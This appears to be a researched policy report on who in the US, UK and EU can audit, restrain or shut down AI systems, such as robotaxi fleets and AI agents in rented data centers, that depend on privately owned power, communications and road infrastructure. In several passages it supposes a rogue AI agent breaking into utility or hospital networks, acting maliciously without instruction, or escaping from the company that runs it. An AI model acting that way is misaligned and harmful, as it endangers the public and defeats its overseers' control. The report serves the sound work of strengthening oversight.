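# Who can audit, restrain or shut down AI systems that depend on privately owned power, communications and road infrastructure

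## What a deployed AI system depends on and who owns it

A deployed AI system is an AI model or an automated driving system that people already use outside the laboratory. It runs on things its maker mostly does not own, including electricity, mobile and fiber-optic networks, computers in another company's building and, if it moves, public streets. In the United States, private companies, cities, states and federal agencies share ownership and oversight of these things, and no one body has authority over all of them. A government that wants to inspect, limit or stop such a system has to work through several owners and regulators.

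Two systems that lean on different parts of this arrangement are a robotaxi fleet and an AI agent in a rented data center.

### A robotaxi fleet

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 of them in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Waymo is the developer because it builds the driving system, and a deployer because it puts that system to use. Other firms do some of the deployer's work. In Phoenix, for example, the company Moove manages and dispatches Waymo's cars, according to *What's next in robotaxis* (Axios, 2026).

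The robotaxis are electric and return to depots for charging and cleaning. A mid-sized market needs four to six depots, by Moove's estimate, and each draws 4 to 12 megawatts. Specialist firms build many of them. One of these firms, Voltera, is backed by the private equity firm EQT and BlackRock's infrastructure arm and has more than 1,000 charging stalls open or under development in 11 cities, according to Axios' *Robotaxi infrastructure draws investor rush* (2026). A depot needs zoning approval and permits from the city and often new wiring from the local utility, and building all of a city's sites can take three years or more. The approvals give the city a say before a depot opens, but very little say over what the cars do on the road.

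Waymo's cars drive themselves using onboard computers, but the fleet still needs a data link to remote assistance staff, who answer the cars' requests for help. The staff do not watch the cars continuously or steer them, and the driving system can reject their advice. The median one-way delay on the link is about 150 milliseconds for US-based staff. The cars also need working streets, and the streets and the data link can fail together. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks at the same time. Waymo has told California's utilities regulator that its cars may request remote advice at dark signals.

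### An agent in a rented data center

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. If an insurance company uses one to settle claims, the insurer is the deployer, and the developer is a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model runs on chips in a data center operated by a cloud firm such as Amazon or Microsoft, which may lease the building from a landlord. A utility supplies the power, and telecommunications carriers supply the fiber.

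*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, defines the AI supply chain as everything from training data and model weights to hardware, cloud providers and update channels, the routes by which a vendor changes software after the sale. These channels matter here because a developer can use them to change the insurer's agent overnight without touching anything the insurer owns. A cloud firm can also serve the same model from several buildings, so the model may handle claims at one address on Monday and another on Tuesday.

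No government body in the United States regulates cloud computing as such. In testimony to a House subcommittee, the retired admiral Montgomery (2026) grouped data centers with telecommunications networks and space systems in the communications and information technology sectors, which the Department of Homeland Security supports. That support does not include supervision. Binding powers over the insurer's agent are divided among the county that zoned the data center, the state agency that issued air permits for its diesel generators, and the state insurance department that supervises the insurer.

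| What the system depends on | Typical owner, robotaxi fleet | Typical owner, AI agent | Typical US regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Private or city-owned utility | The same, sometimes with generation on site | State utility commission, or the city for its own utility; federal energy regulator for interstate lines and wholesale sales |
| Site | Charging firm or fleet operator | Landlord or cloud firm | City or county zoning office; state air-quality agency for generators |
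| Data link | Mobile carrier | Fiber and internet carriers | Federal Communications Commission; cities for access to streets |
| Computing | Fleet operator, in the car and on servers | Cloud firm | No general regulator |
| Roads and signals | City, county or state | Not needed | The owners themselves, under federal standards for signs and signals |
| Model or driving system | Developer | Developer | Federal vehicle safety agency for cars; no general licensing agency for AI models |
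| Day-to-day use | Fleet operator and its contractors | The insurer | State motor vehicle and passenger-service agencies; state insurance department |

### How oversight came to be split

This division developed piecemeal. Private companies strung many of the first electric wires under city permits, and from 1907 states set up commissions to control the prices of these companies, which had become local monopolies. State commissions could not regulate wholesale sales across state lines, so in 1935 Congress put those sales and interstate transmission under a federal agency, now the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and left retail service to the states. Cities, rural cooperatives and federal agencies also built their own systems. Since the late 1990s, grid operators have run much of the high-voltage network. They balance supply and demand across a region, usually without owning the wires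 or power plants. A single data center may therefore buy its power under state rules and receive it over federally regulated lines, while a grid operator checks from minute to minute that there is enough.

For decades, AT&T, a private firm, dominated telephone service and accepted government oversight in return for its monopoly (Cramer, 2024, *Critical Shrinking*). Congress created the Federal Communications Commission in 1934 to regulate interstate service, and the states kept control of local calls. An antitrust settlement broke up AT&T in 1984, but the networks stayed in private hands. Cramer complains that the government wants them protected but has few enforceable policies for doing so.

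Unlike much of the power and communications infrastructure in the US, most roads are publicly owned. Counties, cities and states built them, and Congress began paying for highways without taking ownership, so states own even the interstates. Local governments hold roughly three quarters of public road miles and states about a fifth. The federal government has set safety standards for cars since the 1960s, and states license drivers. That division worked well enough while the driver and the car were separate. A robotaxi's driving system is part of the car, so both levels of government can claim authority over it. California splits its authority between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles approves where driverless cars may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission oversees paid passenger service. When the DMV approved a new Waymo vehicle and more territory, Waymo had to submit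 an updated passenger safety plan to the commission.

An overarching federal scheme covers "critical infrastructure", the systems whose loss would badly damage security, the economy or public health. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes 16 sectors, each with a lead agency, coordinated by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security. The scheme's partnerships are voluntary, so it depends heavily on companies choosing to take part. In March 2025 Homeland Security ended the legal framework for confidential talks with industry and directed federal bodies to pass most of this risk management to the states.

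There are many binding federal rules. In cybersecurity alone, GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, counted 117 regulations on private entities from 37 federal agencies, covering nine sectors. Each agency has authority only in its own area, so an inspector who oversees a utility's network security does not gain the right to inspect the AI model that draws the utility's power.

### Where the 85 percent figure comes from

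Most roads and traffic signals in the United States are publicly owned, while the vehicles, charging points and data links are mostly private. Officials often omit this distinction and say that the private sector owns 80 or 85 percent of the country's critical infrastructure, usually to argue that government must persuade companies because it cannot command them.

In *Is It Really 85 Percent?*, Rosenzweig (2021), a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, looked for the origin of the claim that the private sector owns 85 percent of US infrastructure. The figure was missing from two official studies, from 1997 and January 2001, that should have contained it. It appeared in 2002 in the White House's *National Strategy for Homeland Security*, which describes the private sector as "owner of 85 percent of our infrastructure" and gives no source. Rosenzweig thought it was a good-faith estimate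 without data behind it.

Others then repeated the figure. The Heritage Foundation's *Securing America's Critical Infrastructures* put the share at "approximately 85 percent", and a later White House strategy put it at "an estimated 85%". Rosenzweig found that a 2011 FEMA report cited a 2009 GAO report, which had attributed the number to Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department. A colleague also told him that the figure was deliberately left out of a later Homeland Security review because nothing supported it. The figure is still in use, and MeriTalk reported that a retired utility chief told a cybersecurity summit that the share was "roughly 85% or more".

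The 80 percent version of the claim began as a figure for energy infrastructure alone. CISA's *Energy Sector* says, again without a source, that more than 80 percent of that infrastructure is privately owned. The same sentence appeared in the Department of Homeland Security's *Energy Sector* in 2008, and CISA's text still gives coal's share of US electricity as 48 percent, which is long out of date. By 2026, OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* was applying the 80 percent figure to all critical infrastructure, and to the number of owners and operators rather than the share of infrastructure they own.

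The privately owned share of infrastructure can differ greatly depending on whether one counts organizations or the people they serve. Three students at George Washington University counted both for water, non-nuclear energy, and food and agriculture. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent*, quotes their result for Florida, where private owners held 77 percent of the utilities, but the publicly owned 23 percent served 92 percent of the population. The summary by the industrial-security writer Peterson shows that these figures are for water. Public water systems served 95 percent of people in Texas but only 38 percent in Delaware. The figures for Florida's electricity would look quite different, since private companies serve most of the state.

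Any estimate of the privately owned share also depends on a list of what counts as infrastructure, and the government has struggled to make one. According to the Congressional Research Service, Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and came to include petting zoos and water parks. The Washington Times (2017) reported a Cato Institute estimate that states, localities and private owners together hold 97 percent of non-defense infrastructure. That figure shows that the federal government owns little, but not how the rest is divided. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) says the private sector owns "most" critical infrastructure. A more precise claim would be hard to defend, but "most" doesn't identify who owns the equipment at a particular street corner, where the city may own the signal, a utility the wire and a carrier the antenna.

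### Audit, restrain and shut down

Three powers come up whenever governments discuss control of an AI system, and they require different things of whoever holds them.

To audit an AI system is to obtain and check its records, its data or the system itself, under a right that does not depend on the owner's goodwill. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent seven driverless-vehicle companies 14 questions about their remote assistance, covering how often staff intervene, where they work and how long the data link takes, according to his office. A single senator cannot compel answers, so Markey learned only what the companies chose to send. His office then published the replies and called on the federal vehicle safety agency, which can demand records, to investigate.

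Even a firm legal right to audit an AI system may apply to a company that doesn't hold what the auditor needs. The insurer in the example above can provide its claims files, but the cloud firm has the server logs and the developer has the model. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy technology, notes that infrastructure operators often have no access to the training data of the commercial models they use.

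Restraining an AI system means limiting where, when or how it operates while it keeps running. This takes continuing authority to set conditions, check whether the company meets them, and change them when the software changes. California's approvals of Waymo's territory work this way, whereas a building permit for a depot gives a city no say over later versions of the driving software. Thapa and colleagues describe an engineering form of restraint called bounded deployment, in which an agent has narrow permissions, is isolated from other systems, can have its actions undone, and needs human approval for certain steps. A deployer can adopt these measures on its own, but a regulator can require them only if it has continuing authority over the deployer.

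Shutting down a system means stopping it from operating at all, temporarily or permanently, and it requires fast physical or software control. Cutting the power works badly in both examples. Cars already on the street would keep driving until their batteries ran low, and then need towing. The data center would switch to backup batteries and generators, and the cloud firm might move the agent's work to another building. A software command is quicker, and a fleet operator can use one to send cars to a safe place to park. Advice from remote assistance staff can't replace such a command, because it goes to one car at a time, on request, and the car may not follow it.

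A body can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a utility can disconnect a data center without knowing what its computers are doing, while an auditor who does know may be unable to stop them.

### Who gives the order and who carries it out

When infrastructure is privately owned, the organization with legal authority to give an order is usually not the one able to carry it out. Carrying it out requires owning the equipment, holding the passwords or having staff on site. California's motor vehicle department, for example, can suspend a driverless-car permit, but it relies on the fleet operator to park the cars. Where a contractor such as Moove dispatches the fleet, an order to Waymo must also pass through that contractor. The police can have a stalled car towed, but towing several hundred would be impractical.

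A city that owns its electric utility has both the authority to disconnect a customer and the crew to do it, though it must still follow state law and the utility's service rules. Owning its traffic signals gives San Francisco less control over robotaxis, because a red light stops every driver and the state decides whether robotaxis may operate there.

Private firms can often cut off an AI system without any order to do so. A cloud company's contract typically lets it suspend a customer for breaking its terms, and a developer can withdraw a model from the businesses that use it. Either could act faster than any agency if it chose to and knew that it was the one that should. Thapa and colleagues work through a case in which a grid company, under time pressure, follows a bad recommendation from a vendor's AI assistant. The response is slow partly because nobody has settled whether the vendor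 or the grid company is responsible.

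## Laws that let governments cut electricity or communications

Several American laws let officials interfere with electricity or communications in an emergency. Congress wrote the main ones in 1934, 1935 and 2015 to deal with wars, power shortages and attacks on the grid, and none mentions AI. The question for each is whether officials could lawfully use it against a data center or robotaxi fleet because its AI is dangerous, and whether they could do so within hours.

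Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that neither federal nor state officials could cut off electricity both quickly and legally. If the companies involved refuse to act, they think the realistic route is through the courts. The wording of the laws mostly supports their view.

| Power | Who may use it | Against whom | Trigger | Time limit | Court review |
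|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Secretary of Energy | Owners and operators of power plants, lines and local distribution systems | War, or an emergency such as a shortage of electricity | 90 days, renewable, if the order conflicts with environmental law; otherwise no fixed limit | Rehearing by the department, then a federal appeals court |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Secretary of Energy, after a written finding by the president | Owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment | An attack or solar storm that harms the grid or is about to | 15 days, renewable with a new finding | As for section 202(c) |
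| State disconnection rules | The utility | Its customer | Nonpayment, tampering, unsafe equipment | Until the customer fixes the problem | State commission, then state courts |
| Temporary restraining order | Federal judge | The parties to a case and people acting with them | Immediate and irreparable harm, plus a valid legal claim | 14 days, normally renewable once | Motion to dissolve the order |
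| Communications Act, section 706 (radio) | President | Radio stations and some other transmitters | Proclaimed war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency | As long as the president sees fit | The section provides only for suits over compensation |
| Communications Act, section 706 (wire) | President | Facilities for wire communication | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Six months after the war or threat ends, at most | The same |

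### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

Section 202(c), codified in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, allows an emergency order in wartime, or when the Secretary of Energy determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, "or other causes". The Secretary can act alone or on a complaint, without notice or a hearing, so the procedure allows an order to take effect the same day.

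The Secretary of Energy can order "temporary connections of facilities" and whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity would best meet the emergency. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) interprets this as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. But the actions the law lists all involve making electricity flow. To cut off a data center, the department would have to make the new argument that an order to deliver electricity includes an order to stop delivering it to a particular customer. None of the department's published orders since 2000 even required a power plant to reduce its output, according to the Congressional Research Service.

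Officials seem to have seen the same limit in 1941. The Federal Power Commission, which then held this authority, ordered individual southeastern utilities to connect their lines or supply more electricity, but only recommended using less.

Section 202(c) also doesn't cover most data centers. Under the department's rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, it applies to entities that own or operate equipment for generating, transmitting or distributing electricity. Robotaxi depots and most data centers only buy electricity, so an order would have to go to their utility. A data center with its own generators comes closer to the definition, but the department's 2026 orders on backup generators were meant to keep the generators running during storms and heat waves.

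A utility might also hesitate to obey. The law protects companies that break environmental rules to comply with an order, even if a court later throws the order out, but it does not protect them from customers suing for lost business. A large AI company could lose a great deal of business in a day.

### What counts as an emergency

In May 2025, the Energy Department used section 202(c) to order the private utility Consumers Energy to keep its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan available. The plant was due to close about a week later, and Michigan's utility commission and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the closure. The department kept issuing new orders for the plant, and the resulting lawsuit became a test of how far the department's power under the section extends.

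Law professors Klass and Owen (2026) argue in *The President and the Power Grid* that the Energy Department has stretched the law well beyond its purpose. Congress adopted the section in 1935 to let regulators force "fractious utilities" to cooperate in wars and natural disasters, as Rolsma (2025) puts it in *The New Reliability Override*. Klass and Owen count only seven orders between 1944 and 1977, when the power passed to the newly created department, which didn't use it until 2000. After that the department issued orders for hurricanes, heat waves and grid failures, and almost all lasted less than 90 days. Before the Campbell order, the department had always acted at the request of a utility, a state or a grid operator, but no one requested that order.

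In 1978, a federal appeals court backed the Federal Power Commission's refusal to use section 202(c) in response to the Arab oil embargo. The court saw the section as meant for temporary emergencies and dependence on foreign oil as a continuing problem.

Klass and Owen add an argument from the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear words from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. They don't endorse the doctrine, but the Court confirmed in 2026 that it applies to emergency statutes. They argue that judges who apply it evenly should apply it here, because states have decided for decades which power plants run. The costs are also large. Consumers Energy lost $135 million on the plant by the end of 2025, and one estimate they cite puts the national cost of keeping aging coal plants open at more than $3 billion a year.

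The government's defense relies on the wording of the section. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) argues that Congress gave the Secretary authority "whenever" the Secretary determines that an emergency exists, and that the section doesn't contain the word "imminent". A shortage of power plants can take years to fix, so a Secretary who had to wait until a blackout was close could do little to prevent it. The department cited a 1947 case in which the Federal Power Commission used the section to head off a predicted shortage while current supply was adequate. It also had evidence of strain. MISO had issued alerts on more than 40 of 69 days in the summer of 2025, and a survey projected that the region would be 8.2 gigawatts short by 2030. At oral argument in May 2026, a Justice Department lawyer told the judges that the Secretary decides whether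 an emergency exists and how to respond, according to S&P Global.

Both sides can cite the department's 1981 regulations. The regulations define an emergency to include long supply shortages caused by poor planning, which helps the government. But when the department adopted them, it wrote that a utility "must solve long-term problems itself".

In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Michigan in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. The ruling limits section 202(c) to cases where inadequate electricity supply creates a risk of substantial harm that the department, rather than the states, must act on immediately. An emergency can still be foreseeable. According to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, the court gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that might fail in three years, which would count as an emergency if prevention has to start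 now and the state can't or won't act. The possibility of a shortfall, with no detail about its timing or severity, is not enough.

The Energy Department issued a seventh order to keep the Michigan coal plant open in November despite court objections, and by then the plant's owner had spent more than $300 million keeping it open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). A coalition of states led by West Virginia asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the court's ruling (Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court refused on December 4 (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*).

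The best argument for using section 202(c) against an AI system is the one the government lost, that an emergency is whatever the Secretary determines it to be. Under that reading, "other causes" might include a dangerous agent in a data center. Under the court's reading, the agent would have to threaten the electricity supply. Klass and Owen's reasoning about major questions would also count against such an order, since deciding which software is too dangerous to run is even further from the Energy Department's usual work than choosing power plants.

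Court review is slow, though. The ruling came almost 16 months after the first Campbell order, which had long since expired. A Secretary willing to lose in court later could perhaps get a data center disconnected in the meantime, unless a judge quickly paused the disconnection order.

### Grid security emergencies

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, lets the Secretary of Energy order any emergency measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of the grid's critical equipment. The Applied Physics Laboratory's *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies* (2018) calls these authorities "vast". Before the Secretary can use them, the president must identify a grid security emergency in writing. Such an emergency is a cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, geomagnetic storm or physical attack that seriously harms the reliability of that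 equipment or is about to.

This fits a data center better than section 202(c) does, because "emergency measures" is open-ended and the orders can go to users of critical grid equipment as well as its owners and operators. A data center connected to a high-voltage line is arguably a user, so the order might not have to go through the utility, and could perhaps require the data center to turn off its backup generators too.

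Section 215A still applies only to threats to the grid. If an AI agent were breaking into utilities' control systems, the president and the Secretary could act within hours, provided they knew where the agent was running. If the same agent were emptying bank accounts or helping someone make a pathogen, the section wouldn't apply. Even the attack on utilities raises a legal question, because the section's definition of an emergency requires "a malicious act" for cyberattacks. A person who directs an agent to attack the grid clearly acts maliciously, but it is less clear whether an agent does so when nobody told it to attack.

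### Disconnection by the utility

Utilities routinely disconnect customers under rules that state commissions approve. The usual grounds are unpaid bills, theft of electricity and faulty equipment. In most of these cases, the utility must give written notice and time to fix the problem. It can normally disconnect a customer immediately if there is a physical danger. In Texas, a utility may cut service without notice where a "known dangerous condition" exists, for as long as the condition lasts.

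The rule on dangerous conditions is about hazards such as exposed wiring. Someone could argue that it also covers a dangerous AI system, but a utility has no means of judging what a customer's computers are doing. A utility that guessed wrong would have to defend its decision before the state commission and possibly in court.

Grid operators can order utilities to cut off customers when there isn't enough electricity. A 2025 Texas law makes this easier for data centers by requiring new customers of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them during such cuts. The equipment can cut grid power to some of the largest AI sites, but the law allows its use only in a power shortage. Using it to stop AI systems would require a change in the law but no new hardware, though sites could keep running on backup generators.

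### Injunctions and seizure orders

Courts are more flexible than the Energy Department because they are not limited to a list of approved emergencies. Under federal court rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order binds the defendant and anyone working with the defendant who knows about it. A judge may also be able to use the All Writs Act, a 1789 law, to make a company that is not a party to the case help carry out an order. The Supreme Court approved this in 1977, when it let a court require New York Telephone to help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialed. A similar order might apply to a cloud firm or a utility.

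Someone needs a legal claim before any of this can happen. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors can seek a warrant to seize servers used in a crime. A federal judge can approve a warrant by telephone, so getting one within a few hours is realistic if the evidence is ready. If an AI system is dangerous but hasn't yet harmed anyone or broken a law, it is hard to see what the claim would be.

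Courts have ordered large numbers of servers offline before. In March 2011 Microsoft got a federal court to authorize the seizure of the computers that controlled Rustock, a network of about a million infected machines that sent spam. US marshals helped remove equipment from hosting companies in seven cities. The seizure itself was quick, but Microsoft had filed the case the month before and had been investigating for longer. Seizures can also disrupt other customers, as when FBI agents took servers from a hosting company in Virginia in June 2011 and knocked several unrelated websites offline. A cloud firm that runs an AI agent alongside thousands of other customers' services would have good reason to object to a seizure.

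A court could order a robotaxi operator to park its cars. This works only if the operator complies, but an identifiable company that could lose its property and permits usually obeys a judge.

### The president's wartime powers over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act is the closest thing in current American law to a presidential power to shut down communications, and it sets different conditions for radio and wire. The government can close or take over radio stations if the president considers it necessary for national security or defense and either proclaims a war, a threat of war, or a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or acts to preserve US neutrality. For wire, the president must proclaim a state or threat of war. Congress added the wire provision in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor.

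A robotaxi's data link is a radio connection, so a national emergency might be enough for the president to close the cell sites that carry it. A data center mostly uses fiber, which almost certainly counts as wire, so the president would need at least a threat of war to cut its connection. A foreign government's use of an AI agent against the US might meet that standard, but an agent's escape from a mid-sized American software company would not, on any ordinary reading of the law.

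Once the trigger in section 706 is met, the president can act immediately, and the government owes the owners compensation. The law defines wire communication to include the facilities and equipment that support it, which plainly covers a carrier's switching center. It is much less clear whether the definition covers a whole data center, since most of a data center is used for computing. After the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on emergency statutes, a president who used section 706 to shut down a commercial AI service would probably face a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

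Cutting the radio link would also be a bad way to stop robotaxis, because they would keep driving without remote assistance and everyone else nearby would lose phone service.

### Mobile shutdowns under SOP 303

A separate federal procedure covers turning off mobile service in a particular place. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials shut off service in some New York road tunnels because they feared someone might use a phone to detonate a bomb. The shutdown caused confusion, and in 2006 the government and the carriers agreed on a process called Standard Operating Procedure 303.

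State homeland security advisers, their deputies or federal Homeland Security officials can ask for a shutdown. A federal coordinating center checks the request by asking a set of questions, then contacts the carriers. The shutdown could cover a tunnel or a whole city. The same process restores service afterwards.

The questions are secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued for the full document, and in 2015 a federal appeals court largely upheld the government's decision to withhold it. The procedure doesn't require a judge to approve the request. Because it is an operating procedure, not a statute, it doesn't establish whether a carrier would break any law by refusing.

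SOP 303 is probably the fastest of the federal arrangements, because the people involved know whom to call. But it covers only wireless service, so a data center would stay online through its fiber connection. It also cannot be used to cut off just one customer.

### BART and the limits that followed

The best-known American shutdown of mobile service took place on August 11, 2011, when BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's transit agency, cut service in several downtown stations for about three hours to disrupt a protest against a police shooting. BART did not use SOP 303 and had no court order. It didn't need a carrier's permission because it controlled the power to the underground antennas. Civil liberties groups said the shutdown violated the First Amendment. The Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on such shutdowns in 2012 but did not issue a rule.

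BART's board soon adopted a policy that limited shutdowns to extraordinary circumstances. In 2013 California went further with a law that generally requires government bodies to get a court order before interrupting communications service. In an extreme emergency with an immediate danger of death or serious injury, they may act first and promptly apply to a court afterward. A California city that wanted to cut a robotaxi fleet's data link would have to meet this standard. Unlike BART, it also wouldn't normally control the antennas.

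Some older laws allow individual customers to be cut off for how they use a service. Under a 1961 federal gambling law, a telephone company must disconnect a line, after reasonable notice to the customer, when a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that somebody is using the line for illegal interstate betting. The company is protected from lawsuits if it complies, and the customer can ask a court to restore service. California had a similar rule for telephones used in crime until the state's supreme court struck it down in 1966 because it let police cut people off on their own authority. The replacement rule required a magistrate to find that the crimes posed a significant danger to the public, and the court upheld it in 1979.

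These laws let officials quickly disconnect a specific customer, with protection for the carrier and a judge involved. They apply to particular crimes, and federal law has no equivalent for dangerous software.

### The 2010 "kill switch" bill

In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and impose emergency measures on the owners of critical systems for 30 days, with extensions. Critics called it an internet kill switch.

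The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups asked how the government would decide which systems were critical and how it would protect free speech. The sponsors replied that the bill would narrow the sweeping power the president already had under section 706. The sponsors were partly right, since section 706 has no 30-day limit. But the bill would also have covered private computer networks outside wartime, which section 706 does not clearly do.

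The bill expired without a vote in either chamber. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government cut off all four of the country's national internet providers, and traffic stopped within two hours. When the senators revived their proposal the next month, they added wording that denied the president any authority to shut down the internet. Even without that wording, an American president would have found it harder to shut down the internet as Egypt did, because the US had more than 7,800 internet providers, according to an April 2011 estimate by the Federal Communications Commission.

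### What the contracts allow

Private companies can disconnect a customer on much looser grounds than any of these laws allow. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to any third party. That would cover an AI agent that was breaking into hospital computer systems. Large AI companies negotiate their own cloud contracts, which may give them more protection against suspension but are usually confidential.

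Amazon has used this kind of power quickly. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's service the next night for failing to deal with violent posts. Parler went offline on schedule, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore it.

Colocation companies rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. Their contracts typically let them cut power to equipment that endangers the building or other tenants, and suspend customers who break the law or the company's rules. Colocation companies are less likely than cloud companies to notice a problem, because they don't run the servers. Transit companies, which carry a network's traffic to the rest of the internet, have similar rules about abuse.

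In November 2008, two transit companies cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose customers included some of the world's biggest spammers, after the journalist Brian Krebs sent evidence to the firms that connected it. They acted without a government order, and spam worldwide fell by more than half almost at once. A few days later McColo briefly got back online through another carrier, and spammers used the connection to move their operations abroad. Colgan and colleagues point to the same weakness in disconnecting AI systems, since blocking every network path means reaching many private companies and any missed path is a problem.

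Contracts offer the quickest lawful way to stop an AI agent if the company is willing to use them, but they don't give a regulator the right to make the company act. Officials can share evidence and ask it to act. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that officials may not coerce a company into punishing views they dislike, so their request should be about the danger the agent poses.

### Emergency powers in the United Kingdom

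In Britain, the Energy Act 1976 lets the government control the supply and use of electricity when an emergency affects or threatens supplies. The Electricity Act 1989 lets ministers direct power companies in order to protect their sites or deal with a civil emergency, which it defines as one likely to disrupt electricity supplies. Like section 202(c), these laws wouldn't apply to a dangerous AI system that didn't threaten the grid.

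The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, including loss of life and disruption to money, energy, communications or health services. In such an emergency, the government can make temporary regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament, and can requisition or destroy property. A senior minister can make the regulations alone if waiting for the monarch's formal approval would cause serious delay. The government could plausibly use these powers to order a data center and its backup generators to shut down, or a robotaxi fleet to park, within hours.

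Ministers can use these powers only if the need is urgent, existing laws are inadequate, and the measures are proportionate to the emergency. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days regardless, although the government can make new ones. Courts can review them under the Human Rights Act. Ministers have been reluctant to use these powers and did not do so even during the Covid pandemic.

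The Communications Act 2003 lets a minister require the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a network or service to protect the public from a threat to safety or health, or in the interests of national security. This power is much broader than section 706 because it requires neither a war nor a national emergency and can target a single provider. The law is aimed at companies that provide communications, so an order to cut off a data center would probably go to its carriers.

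A government spokesperson said in 2011 that only a very serious threat, such as a major cyberattack, would justify using the power, and that a company could appeal to a tribunal. The government may also have to pay compensation. Peter Gradwell, a trustee of an internet charity, noted then that a provider that ignored an order would face only a fine. He thought many providers would happily fight an order in court if they considered it illegitimate.

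## Rights to inspect AI systems that span several owners

Officials can't use an emergency power sensibly unless they know which AI system is dangerous, where it runs and who controls it. Most of that information is in private companies' records. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives officials the broadest rights to see such records, but the duties that matter most for infrastructure don't start until December 2027. American inspectors rely mainly on older laws on power grids and car safety, which rarely apply to the companies that supply the AI.

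### Which infrastructure AI the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers must test and document these systems, make them record events automatically and design them so that people can oversee them. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

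These duties were supposed to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards were late and some countries hadn't set up the necessary authorities. They now start on December 2, 2027 for infrastructure systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility could therefore buy a model in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties applying. A vendor that updates its model every few months might lose the exemption, but a regulator would first have to find out about the updates.

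Robotaxis are mostly outside this part of the Act because EU vehicle-approval law covers them. The Act leaves similar requirements for AI to rules made under that law.

The infrastructure category is also narrower than it sounds. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines on it in May 2026. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system qualifies only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and the government has designated its deployer a "critical entity". Deployers don't have to tell vendors about that designation, so a vendor may not know that its product is high-risk unless the customer requests compliance in its purchasing documents.

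The European Commission's examples classify AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that only analyzes traffic flow. In a cloud data center, a system that controls fire alarms is high-risk, but one that predicts network load is not. For electricity, the high-risk examples include a tool that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns. A tool that warns the control room of a likely outage is not high-risk, because staff decide what to do and other safeguards remain.

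The Commission also excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals. It acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but considers the link between the system and the harm indirect. This is hard to reconcile with the July 2026 amendments, under which AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" count as safety components, even if they are used for optimization or convenience. If a regulator cited the amendments to demand a forecasting vendor's records, the vendor could cite the draft guidelines to refuse.

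### Logs, documents and source code

Developers and deployers of high-risk systems must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Each EU country has a "market surveillance authority" that enforces these rules. It can get full access to the developer's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system. To get the source code as well, according to the text of the Act on activeMind.legal, the authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted the other ways of checking, or found them insufficient. An inspector would usually learn more by testing the model than by reading its source code, since the behavior of a modern AI model depends mostly on the numerical weights it acquired in training.

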